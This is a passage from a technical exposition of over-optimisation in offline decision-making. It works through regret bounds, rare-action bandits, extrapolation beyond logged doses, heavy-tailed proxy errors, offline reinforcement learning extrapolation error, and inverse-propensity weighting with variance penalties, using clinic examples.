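$$r_{a^*} - r_{\hat a} = (r_{a^*} - \hat r_a) + (\hat r_a - \hat r_{\hat a}) + (\hat r_{\hat a} - r_{\hat a}) .$$

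The middle term cannot be positive, because no action has a higher estimate than $\hat a$. Dropping it leaves an upper limit on regret that holds for every $a$, including the one that makes the first term smallest. The last term is the overestimation of the chosen action, which cannot exceed the largest overestimation of any action. Regret is therefore at most the smallest value of $r_{a^*} - \hat r_a$ plus the largest overestimation, which is the bound.

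Underestimates do less harm than overestimates because the term for underestimates is a minimum over the available choices, while the term for overestimates is a maximum. Suppose a clinic has 50 excellent treatments and one poor one. If it badly underestimates 49 of the excellent treatments, it can still choose the fiftieth, but if it overestimates the poor treatment enough, it can end up choosing that one instead.

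The bound is exact for the bandit with $K$ poor arms. If at least one poor arm has a logged reward of 1, the first term is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ and the largest overestimation is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. They add up to 0.25, which is the regret. If every poor arm has a logged reward of 0, their estimates are all too low, no arm is overestimated, and both terms are 0.

This is no coincidence. The first term is smallest for the action with the highest estimate, so it always equals $r_{a^*} - \hat r_{\hat a}$. The only slack comes from replacing the overestimation of the chosen action with the largest overestimation on the list, and here the two are equal. Buckman and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general with an even smaller case, in which two options have true values of 0 and 1 and both have a proxy value of 1. If the tie goes to the worse option, the regret and the bound are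 both 1. (Their text sends the tie to the better option, which would make the regret 0.)

Nobody can compute these terms from a log, because they contain the true rewards. A guarantee must instead replace each error with a margin that the error is unlikely to exceed, and an arm with one observation has a large margin even if its estimate is accurate. In the bandit above, a poor arm's estimate can be too high by up to 0.75, so greedy selection is guaranteed a regret of at most 0.75. This bound is the same for one poor arm as for a thousand, because adding poor arms makes a large error more likely but doesn't increase the maximum error.

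According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), most existing methods for learning policies from logs estimate the value of each candidate policy and pick the one with the highest estimate. Their guarantees depend on the worst-covered case, so the papers that propose them assume that the log covers every action reasonably well.

Not every overestimate is dangerous, however. In the clinic whose treatment C really had a success rate of 0.65, the overestimate of 0.10 did no harm because C was the best treatment anyway. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, build this into a guarantee for greedy selection. Number the $k$ arms from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be the regret of choosing arm $i$. Let $u_i = \sqrt{2 \log(k/\delta)/n_i}$ be a margin for the error in its estimate, where $\delta$ is a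 small probability that some margin fails. The average regret of greedy selection is then at most

$$\min_i \Big( \Delta_i + u_i + \max_{j>i} u_j \Big) + \delta .$$

The maximum now covers only the arms that are worse than arm $i$. Under this guarantee, greedy selection is safe only if some good arm and every arm worse than it have plenty of data. Better arms can have hardly any, since choosing one of them by mistake is no loss.

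### How often real problems look like this

Buckman and colleagues argue that most real problems resemble their 1,000-arm example, though they admit it may seem contrived. They assume that an enormous number of policies are bad, many are mediocre and only a few are good. They also assume that most policies have very uncertain values, because data are expensive and there are far more policies than records. The estimates will then be too high for some of the uncertain policies, and greedy selection will choose one of them, which will probably be bad because good policies are rare.

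The second premise does not follow from the number of policies alone. A clinic with ten types of patient and three treatments has 59,049 possible policies, but it needs to estimate only 30 success rates, one for each combination of type and treatment. If the log holds 3,000 patients spread evenly over these combinations, each success rate is an average over 100 patients. Every policy is then well covered, even though there are almost 20 policies for each patient. Poor coverage of many policies in such a clinic comes from uneven logging, for example when doctors hardly ever gave one of the treatments to older patients.

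When decisions come in long sequences, a log may be unable to cover every policy well. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every choice leads to a new situation that no other path reaches. With three options at each of ten stages, the tree has 59,049 paths, each of which counts as a separate policy. However the log is spread over them, at least one path gets no more than one record in 59,049. But they also describe kinds of structure that let a single log cover every policy well, even when the number of situations is very large.

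We need to quantify the first premise, that good policies are rare, because even one good result is evidence of quality. In the earlier bandit, where the well-logged arm always pays 1/2, suppose that a share $p$ of the rarely tried arms pay 1 with probability 3/4 and the rest pay 1 with probability 1/4. If the list is long, greedy selection almost always picks a rare arm that paid 1 on its only trial. A good arm is three times as likely as a bad one to have done so, so the odds that the chosen arm is good are $3p$ to $1-p$. Since 1/2 is halfway between 3/4 and 1/4, greedy selection breaks even with the well-logged arm when these odds are equal, at $p = 1/4$.

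At that point the average rare arm has a true reward of only 0.375, but choosing greedily among them loses no reward. If half of the rare arms are good, greedy selection earns 0.625 and beats the well-logged arm. If only one in twenty is good, it earns 0.32.

A little more data changes the threshold a great deal. With three observations of each rare arm, a perfect record is 27 times as likely to come from a good arm as from a bad one. If the list is long enough to contain some perfect records, the break-even point for greedy selection is one good arm in every 28 rare arms. Greedy selection therefore does harm only when bad arms outnumber good ones by more than the evidence on each arm can offset.

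The shape of the upper end of the distribution also matters. In the two-arm example with normally distributed rewards, over-optimisation caused only a small loss, with one rarely tried arm lowering the average result of greedy selection from 0.99 to 0.97. Ten such arms would raise it to about 1.13, because the best of ten draws from that distribution is usually well above 0.99 and a single observation of each arm is enough to find a fairly good one.

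*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) provides some direct evidence on how rare good policies are. Oller and colleagues generated 10,000 small neural networks with random weights for each of several designs and used them, untrained, as policies for standard control tasks. In CartPole, where the policy has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, most networks of the simplest design did badly and higher scores were rarer, which fits the pyramid. But the count jumped at the very top, with more than 3% of the networks solving the task. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole is too easy to be a useful test of advanced methods, so this result is weak evidence about harder problems, where good policies could be far rarer.

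Buckman and colleagues also point to benchmark tasks on which researchers have often seen overestimation together with poor performance. These results support the general pattern, but the tasks involve neural networks and long sequences of decisions, which introduce other errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance comes from thin data. In Buckman and colleagues' own experiments, greedy selection generally did well when the logged actions were varied enough.

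Xiao and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that caution is the optimal answer to uneven data. They fix the number of observations of each arm and judge a rule by its average regret on the bandit where that regret is largest. By this standard, greedy selection is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule, and so are rules that raise or lower the estimates of rare arms by a suitable margin. An example with one rare arm shows why no rule is best for every bandit. If the arm's true reward is 1/4, the average reward from greedy selection is 0.06 lower than from a rule that ignores the arm. If its true reward is 3/4, the average reward is 0.69 from greedy selection and 0.50 from the rule that ignores the arm.

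*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a similar two-armed case, in which a heavy penalty for uncertainty keeps the decision-maker on the logged arm even when the other is better. An agent without the penalty finds the better arm, but only because it can try both after deployment, which a clinic with a fixed protocol cannot do.

Buckman and colleagues' argument is about the problems people usually face, so the worst-case result does not refute it. The result does mean that the argument depends on facts about those problems, above all on why some actions are rare in the log. If experienced doctors avoided a treatment because they had reason to think it worked badly, its rarity is a sign of low quality, and one or two lucky results should not outweigh it. Most logs of skilled human decisions probably contain many such actions,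 which makes the bad case common. If a treatment is rare only because it is new, or was expensive when the clinic collected its records, its rarity is no evidence about how well it works. Greedy selection may then do no harm, or may even find something better than the usual treatment.

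## When the choice lies outside what the log can show

Decision-makers often consider actions that have no record in the log, unlike most of those discussed so far. A clinic that has only prescribed doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of a drug may be free to prescribe more, but it can only estimate the effect of a higher dose by fitting a model to the lower ones and extending it. If the model is wrong beyond the logged doses, greedy selection can choose a very poor dose even when the data contain no noise.

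Suppose the true reward of dose $x$ is

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 4, \\ 8 - x & \text{if } x > 4. \end{cases}$$

The drug's benefit rises with the dose up to 4, then falls, and doses above 8 do harm. The logged rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The straight line $\hat r(x) = x$ fits them perfectly, so greedy selection always picks the highest dose the clinic permits.

| Highest permitted dose | Proxy value of the chosen dose | True reward |
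|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 |

Selection pressure here is the width of the permitted range. Extending the range to 4 raises the true reward, because the line is still accurate there. Every extension beyond 4 lowers the true reward, while the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. With a limit of 10, the clinic would do better to pick a dose at random between 0 and 10, which gives an average true reward of 1.4.

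A longer log from the same doctors doesn't help. Let each patient's outcome include noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let the log hold $n$ patients at each of the four doses. The standard error of the line's prediction at dose 10 is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n} + \frac{(10 - 1.5)^2}{5n}} ,$$

which is about 0.77 for $n = 25$ and 0.077 for $n = 2{,}500$. The prediction itself stays near 10, and the truth is −2. The extra patients only make the clinic more certain of a wrong answer, because the formula assumes that the reward follows a straight line everywhere. Subtracting two standard errors from each prediction would not change the choice either. With 25 patients per dose, dose 10 would still score about 8.5 and dose 4 about 3.5.

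### Where the pattern stops

This is extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two kinds. In a change of regime, the process that produces the reward is different in the extreme region. The dose example is of this kind because the formula changes at 4. One of their examples is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but the fitted model is too simple to describe it, and its errors are too small to notice in the region the data cover.

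A different dose curve shows how small they can be:

$$x - \frac{x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)}{420} .$$

The curve agrees with the straight line at all four logged doses and also gives −2 at dose 10. Between doses 0 and 3, it never differs from the line by more than 0.0024, so even if the doctors had prescribed every dose in that range, detecting the difference would take several hundred thousand patients with the same noise as before. Detecting it is still possible in principle, whereas no record from below dose 4 can reveal a sudden change at 4.

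Selection can also reach an extreme region without a fitted model. Suppose each candidate has a proxy value $U$ and a true reward $V$, both drawn from standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, and a physical limit excludes every candidate with $U^2 + V^2 \ge 16$. The decision-maker draws $k$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest $U$.

| Winner's proxy value | Average true reward |
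|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.60 |
| 2.9 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 0.74 |
| 4.0 | 0 |

Without the limit, the average true reward would be 0.8 times the proxy value and would keep rising as $k$ grows, which is the harmless Gaussian case. With the limit, a candidate with a proxy value near 4 must have a true reward near 0, which is also the average for unselected candidates. About one candidate in 1,200 has a proxy value above 2.9, and about one in 200,000 has a value above 3.5. Choosing the best of about a thousand is therefore roughly right, and choosing the best of a million does harm. In a log of a hundred candidates, the correlation would be clear but the limit would be almost undetectable.

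Human height is a more familiar example. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, and a randomly chosen man of 2.13 metres would probably play well, though not as well as his height suggests, which is a regressional shortfall. But the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

### A test for telling the two apart

When an estimate computed from a log is wrong about the chosen action, the failure is regressional if the estimate would settle at the action's true reward given unlimited records from the same logging policy and the same estimation method. If the estimate would stay wrong, the failure is extremal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the behaviour can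 change sharply with little warning.

An arm with a single record counts as regressional under this test. Its estimate may be very far off, but it is unbiased, and more records from the same policy would correct it.

An arm with no records needs more care, because its estimate is whatever default the method assigns. A program that starts every success rate at 1 and changes it only when a record arrives will always choose an untried arm. A longer log will eventually correct this, but only if the logging policy gives that arm a positive probability. A fair prior mean is a less dangerous default, because an untried arm is then chosen only when the evidence puts all the others below average, and trying it is right on average.

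The result can also depend on the method when the log rarely covers the extreme region. Suppose one patient in a thousand received dose 5, with a true reward of 3, and the rest were spread evenly over doses 0 to 3. A separate average for each dose would eventually show that 5 is no better than 3. But the patients at dose 5 have so little weight that they would barely affect a straight line fitted by least squares. However long the log, the line would predict about 9.95 at dose 10. The failure is extremal for the line even though the log contains evidence that the line is wrong, and the remedy is a better model.

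The test doesn't suit a proxy that would be imperfect even with unlimited data. If a clinic cares about pain after a year but records it after six weeks, no number of patients will remove the error. The error is still regressional if six-week results predict one-year results equally well for the treatments the clinic selects and for the rest. It is extremal if some of the treatments with the best six-week results, such as strong painkillers, have a different relation between the two results.

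### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise of the same size for every action did no harm in the Gaussian case. That result depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases in which the error is independent of the true reward, again selecting the candidates whose proxy value exceeds a rising threshold $m$.

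Suppose the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate with true reward $g$ passes the threshold $m$ if its error is at least $m - g$. If the error is exponential with mean 0.1, it exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-10x}$. The best candidates are then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to pass as the worst, and this ratio is the same for every threshold above 1. Raising the threshold further therefore leaves the average true reward of the candidates that pass at 0.90.

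Suppose instead that the error follows a power law and exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^4$, for $x$ above 0.1. At a threshold of 2, the best candidates are $2^4 = 16$ times as likely to pass as the worst. At a threshold of 11, they are only $(11/10)^4$, or about 1.5, times as likely to pass. A very high proxy value therefore means that the error is huge, but it gives almost no information about the true reward.

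| Threshold | Average true reward, exponential error | Average true reward, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

In the power-law column, the average rises and then returns to where it started. The fall takes very strong selection, since only about 3 candidates in 100,000 pass a threshold of 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that selecting a share smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The correlation here is 0.987, so following the rule would mean stopping at the top 16%. This is too cautious, because the average true reward keeps rising until about the top 5%.

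If the true reward has a power-law tail as well, the outcome depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. If the true reward's tail is heavier, extreme proxy values come mostly from excellent candidates, and the proxy becomes a better guide at the top. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top candidates turns negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that such results cover particular families of distributions, though they suggest that relative tail thickness matters most.

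Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ an independent error. Their theorem on heavy tails has three conditions:

- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it.
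- The tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by a factor that shrinks faster than $1/t$.

The average of $V$ among cases with $U \ge t$ then returns to its unselected mean as $t$ grows.

The proof divides the possible values of $V$ into four ranges. Very low values are rare. For moderate values, the tail of $X$ is so flat that a slightly higher $V$ barely improves the chance of passing. $V$ and $X$ are unlikely to each supply a substantial part of $t$, because one enormous error is more probable than two fairly large contributions. $V$ almost never reaches $t$ by itself, because its tail is too light. Only the moderate values matter in the limit, and selection leaves their proportions unchanged.

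For light tails, Kwa and colleagues require that $P(X > t+1)/P(X > t)$ falls to zero as $t$ grows, as it does for a normal error. Each further unit of error is then increasingly unlikely, so a slightly higher $V$ gives a candidate a growing advantage in passing the threshold as the threshold rises. If $V$ has no upper limit, its average among the selected cases also grows without limit. An exponential error narrowly fails the condition because its ratio is constant, which is why the true reward levelled off in that case.

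They also consider a decision-maker who maximises the proxy while staying close to a base policy. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a divergence as near to zero as one likes. To build one, raise the total probability of outcomes with a proxy reward above $t$ to $c/t$. These outcomes add at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

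$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{P(U > t)} ,$$

which vanishes as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. If the true reward is light-tailed, it stays near the base policy's level. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study other measures of distance that do limit the proxy reward in such cases.

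### Errors that depend on the true reward

These theorems rely heavily on the error being independent of the true reward $V$. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the error has mean zero for every value of $V$. The error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because among the candidates that have errors, those with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to pass. The example still supports their point, since the true reward no longer grows without limit. It also shows over-optimisation over part of the range, with the average true reward falling from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.34 at a threshold of 3.

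El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error has mean zero and the same variance for every value of the true reward, but its tail is thicker when the true reward is lower. The highest proxy values then come from the worst candidates, and the average true reward falls without limit.

Dependence between reward and error is not enough to make true reward rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. If the two are jointly normal, the average true reward changes in proportion to the winning proxy value, a pattern that Majka and El-Mhamdi extend to correlated errors. Stronger selection then either always raises the average true reward or always lowers it.

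An average of successes and failures cannot be wrong by more than 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed. In a log, dependence between the error and the true reward is more likely to matter. In the bandit with one good arm and many rare poor ones, every large error belonged to a poor arm, which is why greedy selection did so badly even though the errors were bounded and unbiased. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence exists in language models. The scores of the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they think dependence is the likelier explanation for the falls in quality that others have measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes those falls mainly to extremal Goodhart.

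### Algorithms that did worse than their own data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how serious this problem can be in tasks with long sequences of decisions. The methods they studied train a neural network to estimate the value of each action, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. If an action earned reward $r$ and led to situation $s'$, the training target for its value is

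$$r + \gamma\, \hat Q(s', \pi(s')) ,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the network's current estimate, $\pi(s')$ is the action the new policy would take next, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The log contains $s'$, but it may not contain that next action. The network then has to extrapolate, and training copies any error into the values of earlier actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error and name three causes. The log may hold no data near the action. It may also hold too few examples to represent accurately what usually follows an action. Finally, training gives most weight to actions common in the log, so the network may fit poorly on the ones the new policy chooses.

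Three experiments tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each, one agent controlled the robot and produced the log, and a second agent learned only from the log.

- In the first, the log was everything an agent had experienced over a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation added to its actions.
- In the second, both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and on identical data.
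- In the third, the log contained a million steps by an agent that was already fully trained.

The second agent did significantly worse than the first in all three experiments. The second experiment is the most informative, because the agents differed only in which of them chose the actions. When the first agent overestimated an action, it tried the action and recorded the worse-than-expected result. The second agent overestimated actions that the first had no reason to try, so nothing in the log corrected those estimates. In the third experiment, the second agent learned only from good behaviour, but it soon chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control.

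They also proved that, in the simpler case where the learner uses a table of values instead of a network, learning from a log finds the best policy for an altered problem. In that problem, every untried action ends the task and pays its starting value in the table, so learning never corrects an optimistic starting value.

Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this by restricting the learner to actions like those in the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on several Atari games. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the log, and a version of the restricted method did best. Penalties and limits of this kind are still the usual approach, according to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026).

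*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that the estimates from a common type of network tend to continue in a straight line beyond its data, much like those from the clinic's model. The paper measures how far actions lie from the centre of the permitted range, as a share of the maximum distance. In four sets of logged data, this share averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 for the logged actions, and between 0.95 and 0.99 for the actions with the highest estimated value. The greedy choice was usually at or near the edge, as it was for the doses.

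The paper concludes that estimates outside the data should stay below the best estimate inside it. For the clinic, this would mean choosing dose 3 and missing the better dose 4, a small loss compared with that from choosing dose 10. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Mao and colleagues, who found that a limited amount of extrapolation can help if the method controls it. It is hard to know how far to extrapolate, however, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that learning from a log can be unsafe "because it cannot verify extrapolations".

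### A known environment and the wrong reward

Over-optimisation can occur even if the decision-maker knows exactly what every action does. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated environments with no log and no estimation. They gave the optimiser a proxy reward that differed from the true one by a controlled amount, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That share depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

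Their explanation is geometric. They describe each policy by a list of numbers that give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and the average reward of a policy is a linear function on that solid. A policy that steadily improves on the proxy first moves through the interior in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

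A bandit with three actions illustrates this. Each policy divides probability among the actions, and together the policies form a triangle.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | −5 | −5 |

With equal probabilities, the average true reward is 0. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to take probability from C and give it to A and B in the ratio 3 to 2. When C's probability reaches zero, A has a probability of 0.53 and B has 0.47, and the true reward is 2.4. From there, the proxy can rise only if A gains at B's expense, and the true reward falls to 1 once A has all the probability. The true reward rises before it falls because the optimiser first acts on the proxy's large, correct difference between C and the other two actions, and then on its smaller difference between A and B, which ranks them in the wrong order.

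Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose the decision-maker knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most $\theta$. Optimisation should stop as soon as the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Optimising further would lower at least one reward that, given the bound on the angle, could be the true one.

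In the example, the angle is about 26 degrees and the limit is 2.7. The proxy rises by 6.2 per unit of distance on the first leg and by only 0.7 on the second, so the rule stops at the turn, where the true reward is 2.4. But if the true rewards of A and B were 4 and 1 instead, the angle would be smaller, so the same limit would still apply, and the rule would miss an improvement from 2.6 to 4.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the real angle is larger than this limit, the rule may not prevent a fall.

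More data about what actions do would not help here, because the environment was already fully known. The decision-maker needs to learn more about the reward or optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in which optimising a misspecified reward improves on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough.

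### When it is right to maximise the likeliest reward

Maximising a doubtful proxy as hard as possible is sometimes the best policy. Suppose a robot can stand on a left or a right square. There is a 50.1% chance that the true reward is one point for each turn on the left, and a 49.9% chance that it is one point for each turn on the right. The robot cannot find out which. It gets the highest expected reward by going left and staying there forever, rather than moving back and forth, even though the two probabilities are nearly equal.

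This works because the two possible rewards are on the same scale, conflict completely, and have accurate probabilities. Suppose a third square gives 0.7 points per turn if the left reward is the true one and 0.5 if the right one is. Its expected reward is 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so maximising only the likeliest reward would be a mistake. Compromise is also better if each further turn on the same square is worth a little less than the last. The robot should then keep returning to both the left and right squares.

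The dose example has the same structure if the clinic considers both curves. Let $p$ be the probability that the benefit keeps rising with the dose, and $1 - p$ the probability that it peaks at 4. The expected reward of dose 10 is

$$10p - 2(1 - p) = 12p - 2 ,$$

which exceeds the certain 4 from dose 4 whenever $p$ is above one half. A clinic that cared only about the average would then be right to prescribe the highest permitted dose, even though it might well do harm. If dose 10 were poisonous under the second curve, with a reward of −100, $p$ would have to be above about 0.95.

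The clinic fitted only a straight line, which in effect set $p$ to 1. Both curves fit the log perfectly, so the log could not justify that value. Any reasonable value of $p$ has to come from knowledge about drugs in general.

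## How policy search exploits errors in reweighted logs

A clinic that wants to treat different patients differently has to compare policies, but it may not be able to average the rewards for each kind of patient. If age, weight, blood tests and medical history all matter, the log may not contain two patients who are alike. The clinic can fit a model of the reward, but the model may be wrong outside the data, as the straight line was for the doses. Or it can reweight only the recorded rewards, so that the log resembles one the new policy would have produced.

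Suppose the log holds $n$ records, each with a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, and the clinic knows the probability $\mu(a \mid x)$ with which its doctors chose each action. The inverse-propensity estimate of a policy's value is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)} .$$

If doctors gave treatment A to half of a group of similar patients, and the new policy would give it to all of them, the record of each patient who received A counts twice. A record has zero weight if the new policy would never have taken the logged action.

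This estimate is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance. Take one situation $x$ and average over the logging policy's random choice of action:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) .$$

The logging probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the average reward from following $\pi$ in that situation. This requires $\mu(a \mid x)$ to be positive for every action that $\pi$ might take. Agarwal and Kakade's lecture notes, *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (2019), trace the estimator back at least to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

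The calculation holds $\pi(a \mid x)$ fixed while the logged action varies. But a search uses the log to choose its policy, so the winner's $\pi(a \mid x)$ depends on the logged actions and rewards. Suppose a log contains one patient, whose treatment a doctor chose by tossing a coin, and both treatments succeed half the time. The policy "always A" has an estimate of 2 if the patient received A and recovered, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Its estimate therefore averages 0.5, which is correct, and so does the estimate for "always B". But whenever the patient recovers, which happens half the time, one of the two policies has an estimate of 2, so the higher estimate averages 1.0, twice the true value of either policy.

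### An estimate of 2 when no reward exceeds 1

Suppose the doctors chose a certain treatment with probability 0.01, and it appears once in 50 records, with a reward of 1. The weight of that record is 100 for the policy that always gives this treatment, and every other record has a weight of 0. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{50} \cdot \frac{1}{0.01} \cdot 1 = 2.0 ,$$

although no reward can exceed 1. There is no contradiction with unbiasedness. If the treatment really succeeds 20% of the time, about 90% of such logs contain no success with it and give an estimate of 0. The rest give 2.0 or more, and the average is 0.2.

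Agarwal and Kakade show that the variance of the estimate grows roughly with the square of the weights. For this treatment, the standard error is 0.63 with 50 records and would fall to 0.05 with about 8,000.

Searching for the treatment with the highest estimate turns this variance into bad choices. Suppose the doctors give a standard treatment 90% of the time, with a true success rate of 0.6, and each of ten rare treatments 1% of the time, with a true success rate of 0.2. In logs of 50 records, a single success gives a rare treatment an estimate of 2, while the standard treatment's estimate cannot exceed 1.11. A clinic that compares the standard treatment with one rare treatment gets an average success rate of 0.56. If it compares all eleven, the average falls to 0.35. Reweighting makes the problem of rare arms worse, because it can rank a rare treatment above one that has never failed.

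The usual remedy is to cap the weights at some number $M$. With a cap of 10, the single success counts 10 times instead of 100, and the estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.2. The clinic would then choose the standard treatment in almost every log.

However, capping biases the estimate. For a policy that always takes action $a$, the average capped estimate is the true reward multiplied by $M\mu(a)$ whenever $M\mu(a)$ is below 1. Here the factor is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. A rare treatment with a true success rate of 90% would have an estimate near 0.09 no matter how long the log is, so the clinic would never choose it. A fixed cap therefore protects the clinic from being misled by lucky results with rare treatments, but also prevents it from discovering an excellent one.

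### Counterfactual risk minimisation

A cap treats all policies alike, although their estimates differ greatly in reliability. A policy close to the logging policy has weights near 1 and an accurate estimate, while one that often takes rare actions has an estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted records. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed subtracting a penalty for this. Their work uses losses, but for rewards between 0 and 1 their rule is to choose the policy with the highest

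$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{n}} ,$$

where $\hat V_M$ is the capped estimate, $\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the $n$ weighted rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate.

In the example, the rare treatment has an estimate of 2.0 and a standard error of 2.0, so its score with $\lambda = 1$ is 0. The score is 0 with any cap, because an estimate that comes entirely from one record always equals its standard error. In a typical log, the standard treatment has an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.08, so its score is 0.52 and the search chooses it.

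The rule comes from a bound that holds for every policy in the class at once, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$:

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_M(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{18\, \mathrm{Var}(\pi)\, Q}{n}} - \frac{15 M Q}{n-1} .$$

$Q$ is a logarithmic measure of the variety of policies in the class. The bound covers the whole class, including the policy that a search selects. Its constants are too large for direct use on small logs. With $M = 10$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and 50 records, the last term alone is at least 16. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore keep the form of the bound and choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out records.

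They tested the method on four collections of labelled items. A logging policy trained on 5% of the data guessed a set of labels for each item, and the log recorded how many labels were wrong but not which ones. On TMC, which has 22 possible labels, the logging policy got an average of 3.45 labels wrong per item. The policy with the best capped estimate got 2.81 wrong, and adding the penalty reduced this to 2.20. On LYRL, the penalty hardly changed the average, reducing it from 0.921 to 0.918.

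### Propensity overfitting

Adding the same constant to every reward should not affect which policy is best, but it can change which one the search finds. Let $\bar w(\pi)$ be the average weight of the records under policy $\pi$. If every reward increases by $c$, the inverse-propensity estimate changes from $\hat V(\pi)$ to

$$\hat V(\pi) + c\, \bar w(\pi) .$$

For any policy fixed in advance, the average weight has an expected value of 1, but in a particular log it differs between policies. A large positive $c$ therefore favours policies with a high average weight, which are those that repeat the logged actions, while a large negative $c$ favours policies that avoid those actions. In both cases the search can improve its score without finding better actions.

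Later the same year, Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Their example can be adapted to a clinic with 100 types of patient and 100 treatments. The right treatment for a type gives a reward of 2, any other gives 1, and the doctors chose treatments uniformly at random. If the logged patients are all of different types, a policy can repeat the treatment each of them received. Every weight is then 100, so the estimate is at least 100, although the best possible policy is worth only 2. This policy is really worth about 1, because the logged treatments were random.

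Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the right treatment give 0 and the others −1. A policy that gives each logged patient a different treatment from the one in the log has a weight of 0 for every patient, so its estimate is 0, the same as for a perfect policy.

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{SN}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

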